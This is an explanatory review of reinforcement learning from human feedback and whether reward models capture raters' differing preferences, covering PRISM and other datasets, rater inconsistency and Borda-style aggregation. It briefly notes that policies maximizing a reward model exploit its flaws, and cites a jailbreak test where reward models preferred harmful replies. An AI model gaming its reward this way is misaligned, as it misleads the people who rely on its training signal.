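# Can language models trained on human feedback model the preferences of the people who gave it?

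## Feedback training and the two abilities in question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers the model has produced, a second model learns to score answers the way those people judged them, and the first model learns to produce answers that score highly. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and companies still use it as part of turning a language model into an assistant.

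Researchers have many times asked language models trained on human feedback to predict what the people who gave it, or people like them, would choose. Because the models are trained on human preferences, they might be expected to know a good deal about those preferences. The results conflict, partly because "modelling preferences" covers several tasks that have little to do with each other.

### From base model to assistant

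In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" as an example. A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of quiz questions is a plausible document.

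Instruction tuning comes next. Developers collect example conversations of questions followed by good replies and train the model on them with the same next-token objective, usually computing the loss only on the replies. After this training, the model answers "Paris". In 2022, about ten thousand examples, mostly written by people, were enough for this step. Recent open recipes use around a million, mostly generated by other models.

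Then a rater (many papers say "annotator" or "labeler") sees a prompt with two or more answers and marks which is best. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book, that comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Qualities like tone or politeness are also hard to capture in a single correct reply.

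Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, so that it returns a single score for a prompt and an answer instead of predicting the next token. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing.

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model only imperfectly approximates the raters' judgments, and maximizing its score without limit tends to produce answers that exploit its flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the language model's answer probabilities move away from those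 of a reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model that this step started with.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against a reference model.

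The three-step recipe of instruction tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built it with a team of 40 contractors and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as those who had. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and they left open how such models perform on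 inputs where people disagree about the desired behaviour.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further into an assistant using some mixture of these methods. When a post-trained model simulates people better or worse than its base model, RLHF is therefore only one of several possible causes.

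### Being preferred and predicting preferences

Suppose a town council asks a hundred residents whether to close the main street to cars, and sixty say yes and forty say no. An assistant asked the same question explains fairly how closure would reduce noise, improve air quality and disrupt deliveries, and suggests trying it for a month. All hundred residents might well prefer that reply to one that flatly takes a side. If they are the raters, training will reinforce the balanced reply.

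All hundred comparisons favor the balanced reply, and they could have done so even if the town had split 40/60 or 90/10. A model can therefore learn from them to write the balanced reply without learning who would choose what. It may still have some idea of the split, but that knowledge would come from polls and local arguments in its pretraining text, not from the feedback. Conversely, a polling analyst could forecast the 60/40 split exactly and still write replies that nobody likes.

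Feedback training uses both abilities, but in different models. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which output their labelers would prefer, then trained the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. If the residents had compared a bare "yes" with a bare "no", their judgments would have split 60/40. A reward model could have learned that split, but the assistant would have received only a score. A standard reward model also takes no information about who is judging, so it doesn't predict any particular person's preferences.

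### Whose preferences, and how to ask

Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem with feedback from people whose preferences differ. Before fitting a richer model, someone has to decide whose preferences it should represent. Three targets recur in the research.

- **The average rater.** Which of two answers does the pool of raters, taken as a whole, tend to prefer? In the town the answer is "yes", and an ordinary reward model exists to supply this kind of verdict.
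- **A named group.** How do the group's answers divide? For all residents the correct answer is 60/40. It might be 75/25 for residents under thirty and 35/65 for shopkeepers, and a model that gives 60/40 for everybody has missed both.
- **One person.** What will this particular shopkeeper choose? Here the correct answer is a single option, and the figure for shopkeepers in general gives only the odds.

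There are also two ways to ask a model the question, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls emulation and estimation.

In emulation, the model answers as one member of the group. The prompt might be part of an interview in which the participant has just said that she keeps a shop on the main street, and the interviewer then asks about the closure. The model writes her reply. A researcher repeats this a hundred times and counts the yeses and noes. If the answer options are lettered, the researcher can read the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token, without sampling replies.

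In estimation, the researcher directly asks the model what percentage of shopkeepers would say yes and what percentage no, and the model outputs numbers.

A model can be much better at stating a distribution of answers than at sampling from it. An assistant that has settled into one balanced reply may give that reply a hundred times when asked to play a hundred different shopkeepers, yet still give a sensible estimate of the percentage of shopkeepers who hold a particular view. A sociologist who knows the figures would also struggle to improvise a hundred shopkeepers in the right proportions. A result on one ability is therefore weak evidence about the other, so *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) scores them separately.

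### Measuring a match

For groups, the usual measure is total variation distance (TVD). Write H(i) for the share of the human group that chooses option i, and M(i) for the share of the model's answers that do. Then

TVD = ½ × Σ |H(i) − M(i)|, summed over all the options.

A perfect match gives 0 and two distributions with no overlap give 1. Take a model that always gives the majority answer in the town, so that its shares are 1 and 0 against the residents' 0.6 and 0.4:

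TVD = ½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4.

That means forty of every hundred simulated residents would have to change their answer for the totals to be right. Meister and colleagues average this distance over questions and groups to get one score per model, where lower is better.

A model that picks between the two answers at random, with no information about the town, has a TVD of only 0.1 from the residents, far lower than the model that correctly identified the majority. A low TVD is therefore easy to get on questions where people divide fairly evenly, and a model's score means little until one compares it with the score for spreading answers evenly over the options.

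Ordered scales, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", need Wasserstein distance, which weights each misplaced share of answers by the number of steps it would have to move. Total variation distance counts an answer one step off as heavily as one three steps off.

For individuals, the right measure is accuracy, the share of a person's choices that the model gets right, compared with a self-consistency baseline. People do not always agree with themselves, so nobody should expect a model to reach 100%. How consistent they are depends on the task. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had 1,052 American adults repeat a set of questions from the General Social Survey after two weeks, and the two sets of answers agreed 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample was right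 59.3% of the time. On those questions, knowledge of a particular person could therefore improve on that guess by about twenty percentage points.

The baseline can be lower still for judgments of AI answers. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked with four models, rated each conversation on a scale and also ranked the models. Within one sitting, the model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

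The baseline, how often people agree with their own earlier answers, is a practical ceiling on prediction accuracy, but a forecaster can exceed it. If someone answers a question at random and says yes 80% of the time, they will agree with their own earlier answer only 68% of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

Group and individual measures can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. The model that always says yes predicts sixty of the hundred residents correctly, with a TVD of 0.4. A model that answers yes or no at random in the proportions 60/40 matches the town as a whole better, with a TVD of about 0, but predicts only roughly fifty-two residents correctly. Park and colleagues similarly warn that, in real simulations, a model can predict each person's answers well and still understate how much people vary.

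### Simulated people in use

This matters in practice because AI evaluation, AI training and social research now commonly rely on models to predict what people want.

A language model can play the user when an assistant is tested in conversation, and it is cheaper than a person and always available. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, describe simulated users as widely used both to write the user's side of the conversation and to judge the result. They compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and models with greater general ability did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, reports several similar findings, in which overly polite and cooperative simulators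 make the test easier than real users would. Research on personalised assistants is especially vulnerable to this problem because, as Kirk and colleagues observe, it often evaluates its methods on simulated users and not on the people the methods are meant to serve.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) covers assistants trained by reinforcement learning on conversations with simulated users. The choice of simulator shapes the resulting assistant, so the simulator's errors carry over into it. Models also replace human raters. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgments have little noise and more bias. Noise averages out over enough comparisons,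 but a model trained on these judgments will still learn any consistent mistake about what people prefer.

Social scientists use simulated respondents to pilot survey questions and interventions, to guess at reactions to a sudden event before any data exist, and to support decisions on policy and products. They usually need a figure for a population, and a convincing individual reply is weak evidence that the figure is right. Asking several models does not confirm the figure either. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that simulators may agree because they share an error, so any correction of their estimates still has to be checked against answers from people.

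## What the raters' judgments record

A model can learn about its raters only from the judgments that developers store, and these records usually contain little information. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues describe, each entry holds a prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected. In one of their examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The entry shows that the rater preferred GPT-4's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa, to another model's answer, Jacob Zuma, but it doesn't identify the rater.

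Suppose a developer stored the town's hundred judgments on closing the main street without recording who gave each one. The developer could count sixty entries for "yes" and forty for "no", but could not find out that most of the shopkeepers said no. The developer also could not tell whether the town had sixty firm supporters and forty firm opponents, or whether everybody would say yes six times out of ten. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who gave each answer and asking the same people again. In practice even the 60/40 split is usually missing, because many preference datasets have only one rater for each prompt.

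Most early datasets did not keep usable rater identifiers. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people but no way to link a comparison to the person who made it. Partial exceptions include OpenAssistant, which asked contributors for optional demographic details. But where developers dropped the identifiers, no later training method can recover who preferred what. Outsiders often cannot inspect the judgments at all. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data.

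Some early models at least have a description of their rater pool. Nineteen of InstructGPT's 40 contractors answered a demographic survey. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, nine in ten had a degree, and more than four in ten lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh. The raters who supplied most of the feedback for Anthropic's 2022 assistant all lived in the United States. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports these figures together and introduces a dataset designed to keep ratings linked to the people who gave them.

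### The PRISM dataset

In late 2023, the PRISM researchers used the crowdwork site Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. A pseudonymous ID links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

Participants first filled in the profile. They gave their age, gender, education, religion and other demographic details, described their own values in a few sentences, and wrote in their own words how an AI model should behave. They also used sliders to rate how important various qualities were in a model. Nearly everybody wanted factual and helpful answers. Participants agreed much less on whether a model should reflect their own values, and those scores varied widely, with an average of 54 out of 100.

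Then 1,396 of them talked with models, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. The participant wrote an opening message, and up to four of 21 models replied. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The top-rated model continued the conversation and offered two replies at each later turn. Afterwards, participants rated the winning first reply on the qualities from the survey, said which of those had mattered to their choice, and described what would have been an ideal conversation. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people to apply their own standards.

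This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. The 530 people in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X experiment came from the same pool, two years later.

PRISM's sample is much more varied than earlier ones but still far from representative of the world's population. About 65% of participants are white, 59% have a degree, and 99% of the text is in English. Almost half live in the United States or the United Kingdom, partly because the researchers recruited census-matched samples in those two countries. Some other groups are very small. The sample includes only 19 Nigerians and 31 Muslims, and 91 of the 118 participants born in Africa came from South Africa. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM for this Western skew.

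The choice of raters affects who gets a model they like. Kirk and colleagues tested this by drawing groups of raters from the census-matched samples, letting each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and checking how other participants had rated that model. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model, and groups drawn from a single demographic tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the American data, the choices of a hundred white raters were better for the population on average than those of a hundred representative raters, but worse for non-white participants. No model satisfied everyone. The most popular one had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among the few models on screen.

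### The answers on offer

Knowing who the raters are does not help much if the answers they compare are all alike. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that speaks of faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the replies are secular, a religious rater will still pick one, but the choice will not show whether they would have preferred a religious reply.

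This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which found that the problem is common. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected the answers to differ in values, such as traditional versus secular, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. People's choices varied a great deal within each country, but the English answers of 21 language models hardly varied and fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model produced four answers to a prompt by independent random sampling, the usual method, only 15% of the sets contained any answer that leaned traditional.

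The researchers then tested how this affects training. They took PRISM's prompts and original answers and had GPT-4o relabel the comparisons, always favouring the answer closer to one chosen value. This simulated a rater with a single fixed preference, which ought to be easy to learn. Yet models fine-tuned on these labels beat their untuned versions only about as often as chance. The researchers then asked one model to write four replies reflecting diverse values and repeated the test with those answers. The win rates rose to roughly 70–90%. The same judge labelled both sets, so its mistakes cannot easily explain the difference. PRISM's participants may have had strong preferences about tradition or security that they had no chance to express in their ratings.

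Zhang and colleagues collected a new dataset, Community Alignment, using these deliberately varied answers. Their comparison with the two earlier datasets shows what else changed:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Judgments linked to raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
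| Median conversations per rater | Unknown | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for modelling groups because ten or more people judged the same answers. A researcher can see how they divided and use the rater IDs to tell who was on which side. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. They come from the same five countries as the survey respondents, but they are paid workers from a data-labelling platform, and only a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Because the answers are varied, the judgments show which way people lean when values are at stake, but not how often values decide between two ordinary answers.

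### What raters reward

Preferences also differ between settings. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of answers that best explain people's choices in seven datasets. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break the internal representation of a text into features, with so few active at once that a person can describe each in words. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while the raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavoured them. Voters on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

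Reddit's users and PRISM's participants are different people, so this does not show that anyone's taste changes between settings. Many PRISM participants might enjoy a joke on Reddit but not want one from an assistant they are being paid to assess. Either way, a model needs information about where people will read a joke to predict correctly whether they will prefer it.

PRISM has both a survey and ratings from the same people, so researchers can also check whether people reward what they say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared answers to the same prompt and found that length had the strongest influence of the features they measured, though the survey did not ask about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher, with other measured features held equal. Refusals and disclaimers lowered scores by about two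 points. Cautious phrasing made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

A second test suggests that people's stated priorities contain real information about what they want, but that it is hard to translate into properties of a text. Participants who gave a quality high priority did not, on average, reward the textual features that the researchers had chosen to stand for it, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality, but they did give higher ratings to models that *other* participants had found strong on that quality. This effect disappeared when each priority was paired with a different quality. Requests in people's own words were more useful for length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

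Chen and colleagues also found stable differences between participants, especially in how much they liked long answers. But participants had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate any one person's taste well. The median of 26 in the Community Alignment dataset should help, and Movva and colleagues improved their predictions on that dataset by giving each rater separate weights for subjective features.

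### Ratings without a preference behind them

In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings express no preference at all, rather than recording one poorly. They argue that developers should check for such ratings before deciding how to combine raters' judgments.

People who are asked for an opinion they do not have often give one anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, the answers people gave at different times were only weakly correlated. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why describing a treatment by its 90% survival rate leads to different choices than describing it by its 10% mortality rate.

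Raters may also interpret the question differently. When asked which answer is more "helpful", one person may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Each can be consistent, so asking them again will not reveal the misunderstanding. A developer who sees only the disagreement may start personalising the model when the problem is unclear instructions.

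Ghafouri and colleagues tested raters' consistency in two datasets. One of them, PRISM, did not deliberately repeat questions, but participants sometimes had nearly the same exchange twice. The researchers found 683 such pairs by measuring text similarity, and called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. Overall, 136 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, so the raters who supplied many pairs must have been inconsistent much less often.

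In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. These 44 cases were in the sample because their scores clashed, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Some of the clashes may also reflect which other answers were shown. PRISM's participants rated opening answers next to up to three others, and a plain greeting might reasonably get a lower score beside better ones.

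The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a request to a model is, rather than choices between answers. Developers use similar judgments in safety training. The researchers examined seven pairs of similar requests that 100 people had rated. Three of the pairs meant the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings for those three differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

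The less consistent half of the raters on PluriHarms were also more lenient, giving harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that gap, although Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the 13.2 points as the shift that filtering produces. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

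These results show that filtering raters can change the labels, but not that it improves them. A rater who scores almost every request near 100 will look very consistent, so a consistency filter may partly select for strict raters. The researchers acknowledge that whether filtering produces a better reward model is an open question.

In many comparisons, one answer is clearly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters' choices in these cases are likely to reflect stable preferences. For example, a rater who preferred an answer naming the correct president of South Africa to one naming the wrong person would very probably do so again. They also accept that a preference can be real even if the rater's choice varies. A person who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can defend training on it.

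A person with no view, swayed by the wording or by which answer came first, could produce the same 75%. Inattention could too, although inconsistencies reportedly persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Telling these cases apart requires repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. Doing this for every item would be expensive, but repeating even a small share would be informative.

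Checks of this kind are routine in survey design, and D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue for viewing RLHF as a survey as well as a form of content moderation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adopts the survey view based on its finding that interface design influenced the preferences people expressed in sequential decision tasks.

### Whom the raters speak for

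A survey usually asks respondents for their own views, but developers do not always want that from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have: extension, evidence and authority.

When raters serve as an extension of the designers, they judge cases on behalf of designers who have no time to judge every case themselves. A good rater predicts what the designers would say, and the designers can overrule any judgment they disagree with. When raters provide evidence, they help the designers learn either a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or what a community thinks. Expertise matters for questions of fact, but raters who show what a community thinks can be a representative sample with no special knowledge. When raters have authority, they are a representative group with some right to decide how the model behaves, and their decision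 gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken.

The roles call for different raters and different checks. Suppose the town council wants a chatbot to answer questions about the street closure. If the raters are extending the council's judgment, it makes sense to test them against answers that officials have already marked and drop those who often disagree with the officials. If the raters are there to show what residents think, the same test would remove people whose views the council needs to hear. Low agreement among raters is likewise a warning sign when there is one right answer, but an ordinary finding when residents differ.

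PRISM best fits the evidence role, as a poll of what people value. It has representative samples for two countries and gave participants no rules about what makes a good answer, but Kirk and colleagues say they could not give participants the power to change deployed models. For commercial models, it is often hard to tell which role the raters had. D'Alonzo and colleagues read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards and judged that the company had disclosed too little about RLHF for readers to evaluate how its models handle differing views.

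If raters were extending a company's policy, a model could learn perfectly from their judgments and still know little about the raters' own preferences. The raters' role also affects how developers should combine conflicting judgments. Coyne argues that a single majority verdict is often appropriate when raters are extending a policy, since their disagreement can count as noise around the designers' view. When their judgments are evidence of what a community thinks, developers need to estimate how opinion is divided, and recording a 60/40 split as "yes" discards that information.

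## How a reward model merges raters who disagree

Training an ordinary reward model merges raters' judgments, even if the developer keeps every judgment and never takes a majority vote. The model gives each answer the same score regardless of who will read it, so when raters disagree, fitting the model combines their conflicting judgments into one score. How it combines them depends on the formula that connects scores to judgments.

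### One score per answer

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, e is about 2.718, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a lead of 2.2 about 90%.

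Each comparison in the training data then adds a loss:

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

With the natural logarithm, a choice that the model gave a 90% chance adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it gave a 10% chance adds 2.30. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss. If sixty residents of the town prefer "yes" and forty prefer "no", the total is smallest when the score for "yes" is about 0.4 higher than the score for "no", which corresponds to a predicted 60/40 split. A reward model can therefore store how the raters divided on a single pair.

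But the model treats every judgment as the same underlying score plus random noise, an assumption set out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Under this assumption, the forty who said "no" lean slightly towards "yes" like everybody else and chose "no" by chance. Disagreement can appear only as a smaller gap between two scores, and two equally good answers also produce a small gap.

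### Why the compromise wins

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to a question about a town's main street. Reply A recommends closing it to cars permanently, B recommends a one-month trial closure, and C recommends leaving it open. Sixty percent of raters rank the replies A, B, C. The other forty percent rank them B, C, A. The developer shows each pair equally often, to raters picked at random.

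Reply A beats B in 60% of judgments and C in 60%, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A in 40% and C every time, for an average of 70%. C beats A in 40% and never beats B, for an average of 20%. The fitted reward model gives B the highest score, although most raters put A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of the same pattern with five people and three colours. Three of the five like blue best, but red wins because it has seven pairwise victories and blue has six.

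An answer's average chance of beating another candidate is its Borda count, a term from voting theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that, as in the example, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count when there is "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the judgments but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

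The proof rests on what the scores look like once training can no longer reduce the loss. At that point, each answer's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average. (An optional penalty on large scores changes the numbers but not the ranking.) Raising an answer's score raises its predicted average, so an answer that really wins more often must end up with a higher score. In the street example, the scores come out at about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which imply these predictions:

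| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A (close) over B (trial) | 60% | 42% |
| A (close) over C (leave open) | 60% | 78% |
| B (trial) over C (leave open) | 100% | 82% |

The model has each reply's average right and all three pairs wrong. It even predicts that most raters prefer the trial to permanent closure.

B also doesn't need to do people the most good on average to win. Siththaranjan and colleagues attach benefits to a nearly identical case. Their first option gives 60% of people a benefit of 10 and the rest nothing, the second gives 90% a benefit of 3 and the rest 1, and the third gives everyone 2. The second option gets the highest score, even though the first has the highest average benefit (6, against 2.8 and 2) and a majority prefers the first to either alternative.

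The result also depends on which replies are in the pool. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B by 60 to 40. If the pool instead contained four paraphrases of A, with raters indifferent between them, each would average 0.54 against B's 0.52, and A would win. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this is a practical problem. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to feedback training, describes a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others in the pool, though someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

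Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% who want closure falsely ranked the trial last, A would win with 0.6, and the data would not reflect their real opinion of the trial.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A would come first because it wins both its contests, and the labels would not record that 40% of raters put it last.

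Real reward models only approximate either rule. They have to score answers that nobody has compared, so they compute every score from the same parameters, and fitting some comparisons better can make them fit others worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of an answer, can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

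### Many populations, one set of scores

Nobody could tell from the scores 1.55, 1.24 and 0 that the raters came in two groups. A single group with a mild, shared preference for the trial could have produced them. If the developer had dropped the raters' names, the comparisons wouldn't show the two groups either, because raters who all chose A over B six times in ten, A over C six times in ten and B over C every time would leave the same anonymous data.

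The town's anonymous 60/40 split was ambiguous in the same way. It could come from two firm camps or from residents who all waver. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, in which twenty people are firm supporters and eighty have no preference but pick at random because the form has no option for that. The non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe could be hidden in the data this way. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three populations, because they all produce the same proportions.

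Asking people the same question twice helps distinguish firm disagreement from wavering. In the town, two different residents disagree 48% of the time in either case. Residents also disagree with their own earlier answers 48% of the time if everybody wavers, but never if everybody is firm. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two rates measures the lasting disagreement between people. Finding the people without a preference requires a "no preference" option. Their model assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their underlying view is fixed, so someone who remembers and repeats an earlier answer would look firmer than they are.

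### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell curve. The chance that A beats B is then the chance that a random draw from A's curve is higher than one from B's:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

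Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Wide curves pull the prediction towards 50%. The other version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels, so it can show two peaks, one for people who love an answer and one for people who hate it.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The hidden context was therefore the instruction the raters had followed, not a difference between groups of people. At first the models could infer the instruction from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

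They tested whether the models detected the mixture by calculating r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the mixture. For the ten-level version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions had therefore detected that their inputs lacked some information, even though nobody had labelled what was missing.

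The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, each with one safe and one harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. Judging each reply by the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13.4% with the ten-level version, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. A reply that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range, so using the bottom of the range gives it a low score.

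Even a perfect spread of scores would not show who holds which view. In the street example, the ideal output for A would have one peak at a high score for 60% of raters and another at a low score for 40%. It could not show that the 40% are mostly shopkeepers, because the model never receives information about the raters. It also could not show whether the people who dislike A are the same people who like C, because the formula draws the two scores independently. Predicting one person's choices across several questions depends on both kinds of link.

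The size of the spread is hard to interpret too. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the bell-curve version leaves all its predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale. The r² ratio does not change either, because the doubling cancels out. To set the scale, Fang and colleagues add two rough labels for individual answers: whether an answer passes a low threshold and whether it passes a high one.

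### Whether reward models notice disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary disagreement between raters, rather than the artificial conflict built into HH-RLHF. It used MultiPref, where four raters judged each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five did. A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did.

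The researchers read a sample of these pairs to find out why raters had disagreed, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of each. Errors in the answers, which some raters may have missed or minded less, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively, so most of the disagreement was about taste or interpretation.

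A reward model that had learned where people disagree should give the two answers in a contested pair closer scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether this score gap could identify contested pairs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random strongly contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. Reward models with a single score per answer got 0.40 to 0.49, so their gaps were, if anything, slightly larger on contested pairs. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's did not fix this. Two large published reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, did no better.

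The Bradley–Terry formula alone does not explain a result this poor. It can represent a 60/40 split on a pair that appears many times in the training data, but these pairs were new, and the models had not learned what makes an answer divisive.

Distributional models did better, at 0.55 to 0.65. A version with the bell-curve loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored lowest of these and was also much less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. A new version that used ties and the strength of preferences reached 0.62 on MultiPref and matched the ordinary models' accuracy. The best detector predicted how raters would distribute their scores from 1 to 5. A detector at 0.65 still gets the order wrong about one time in three.

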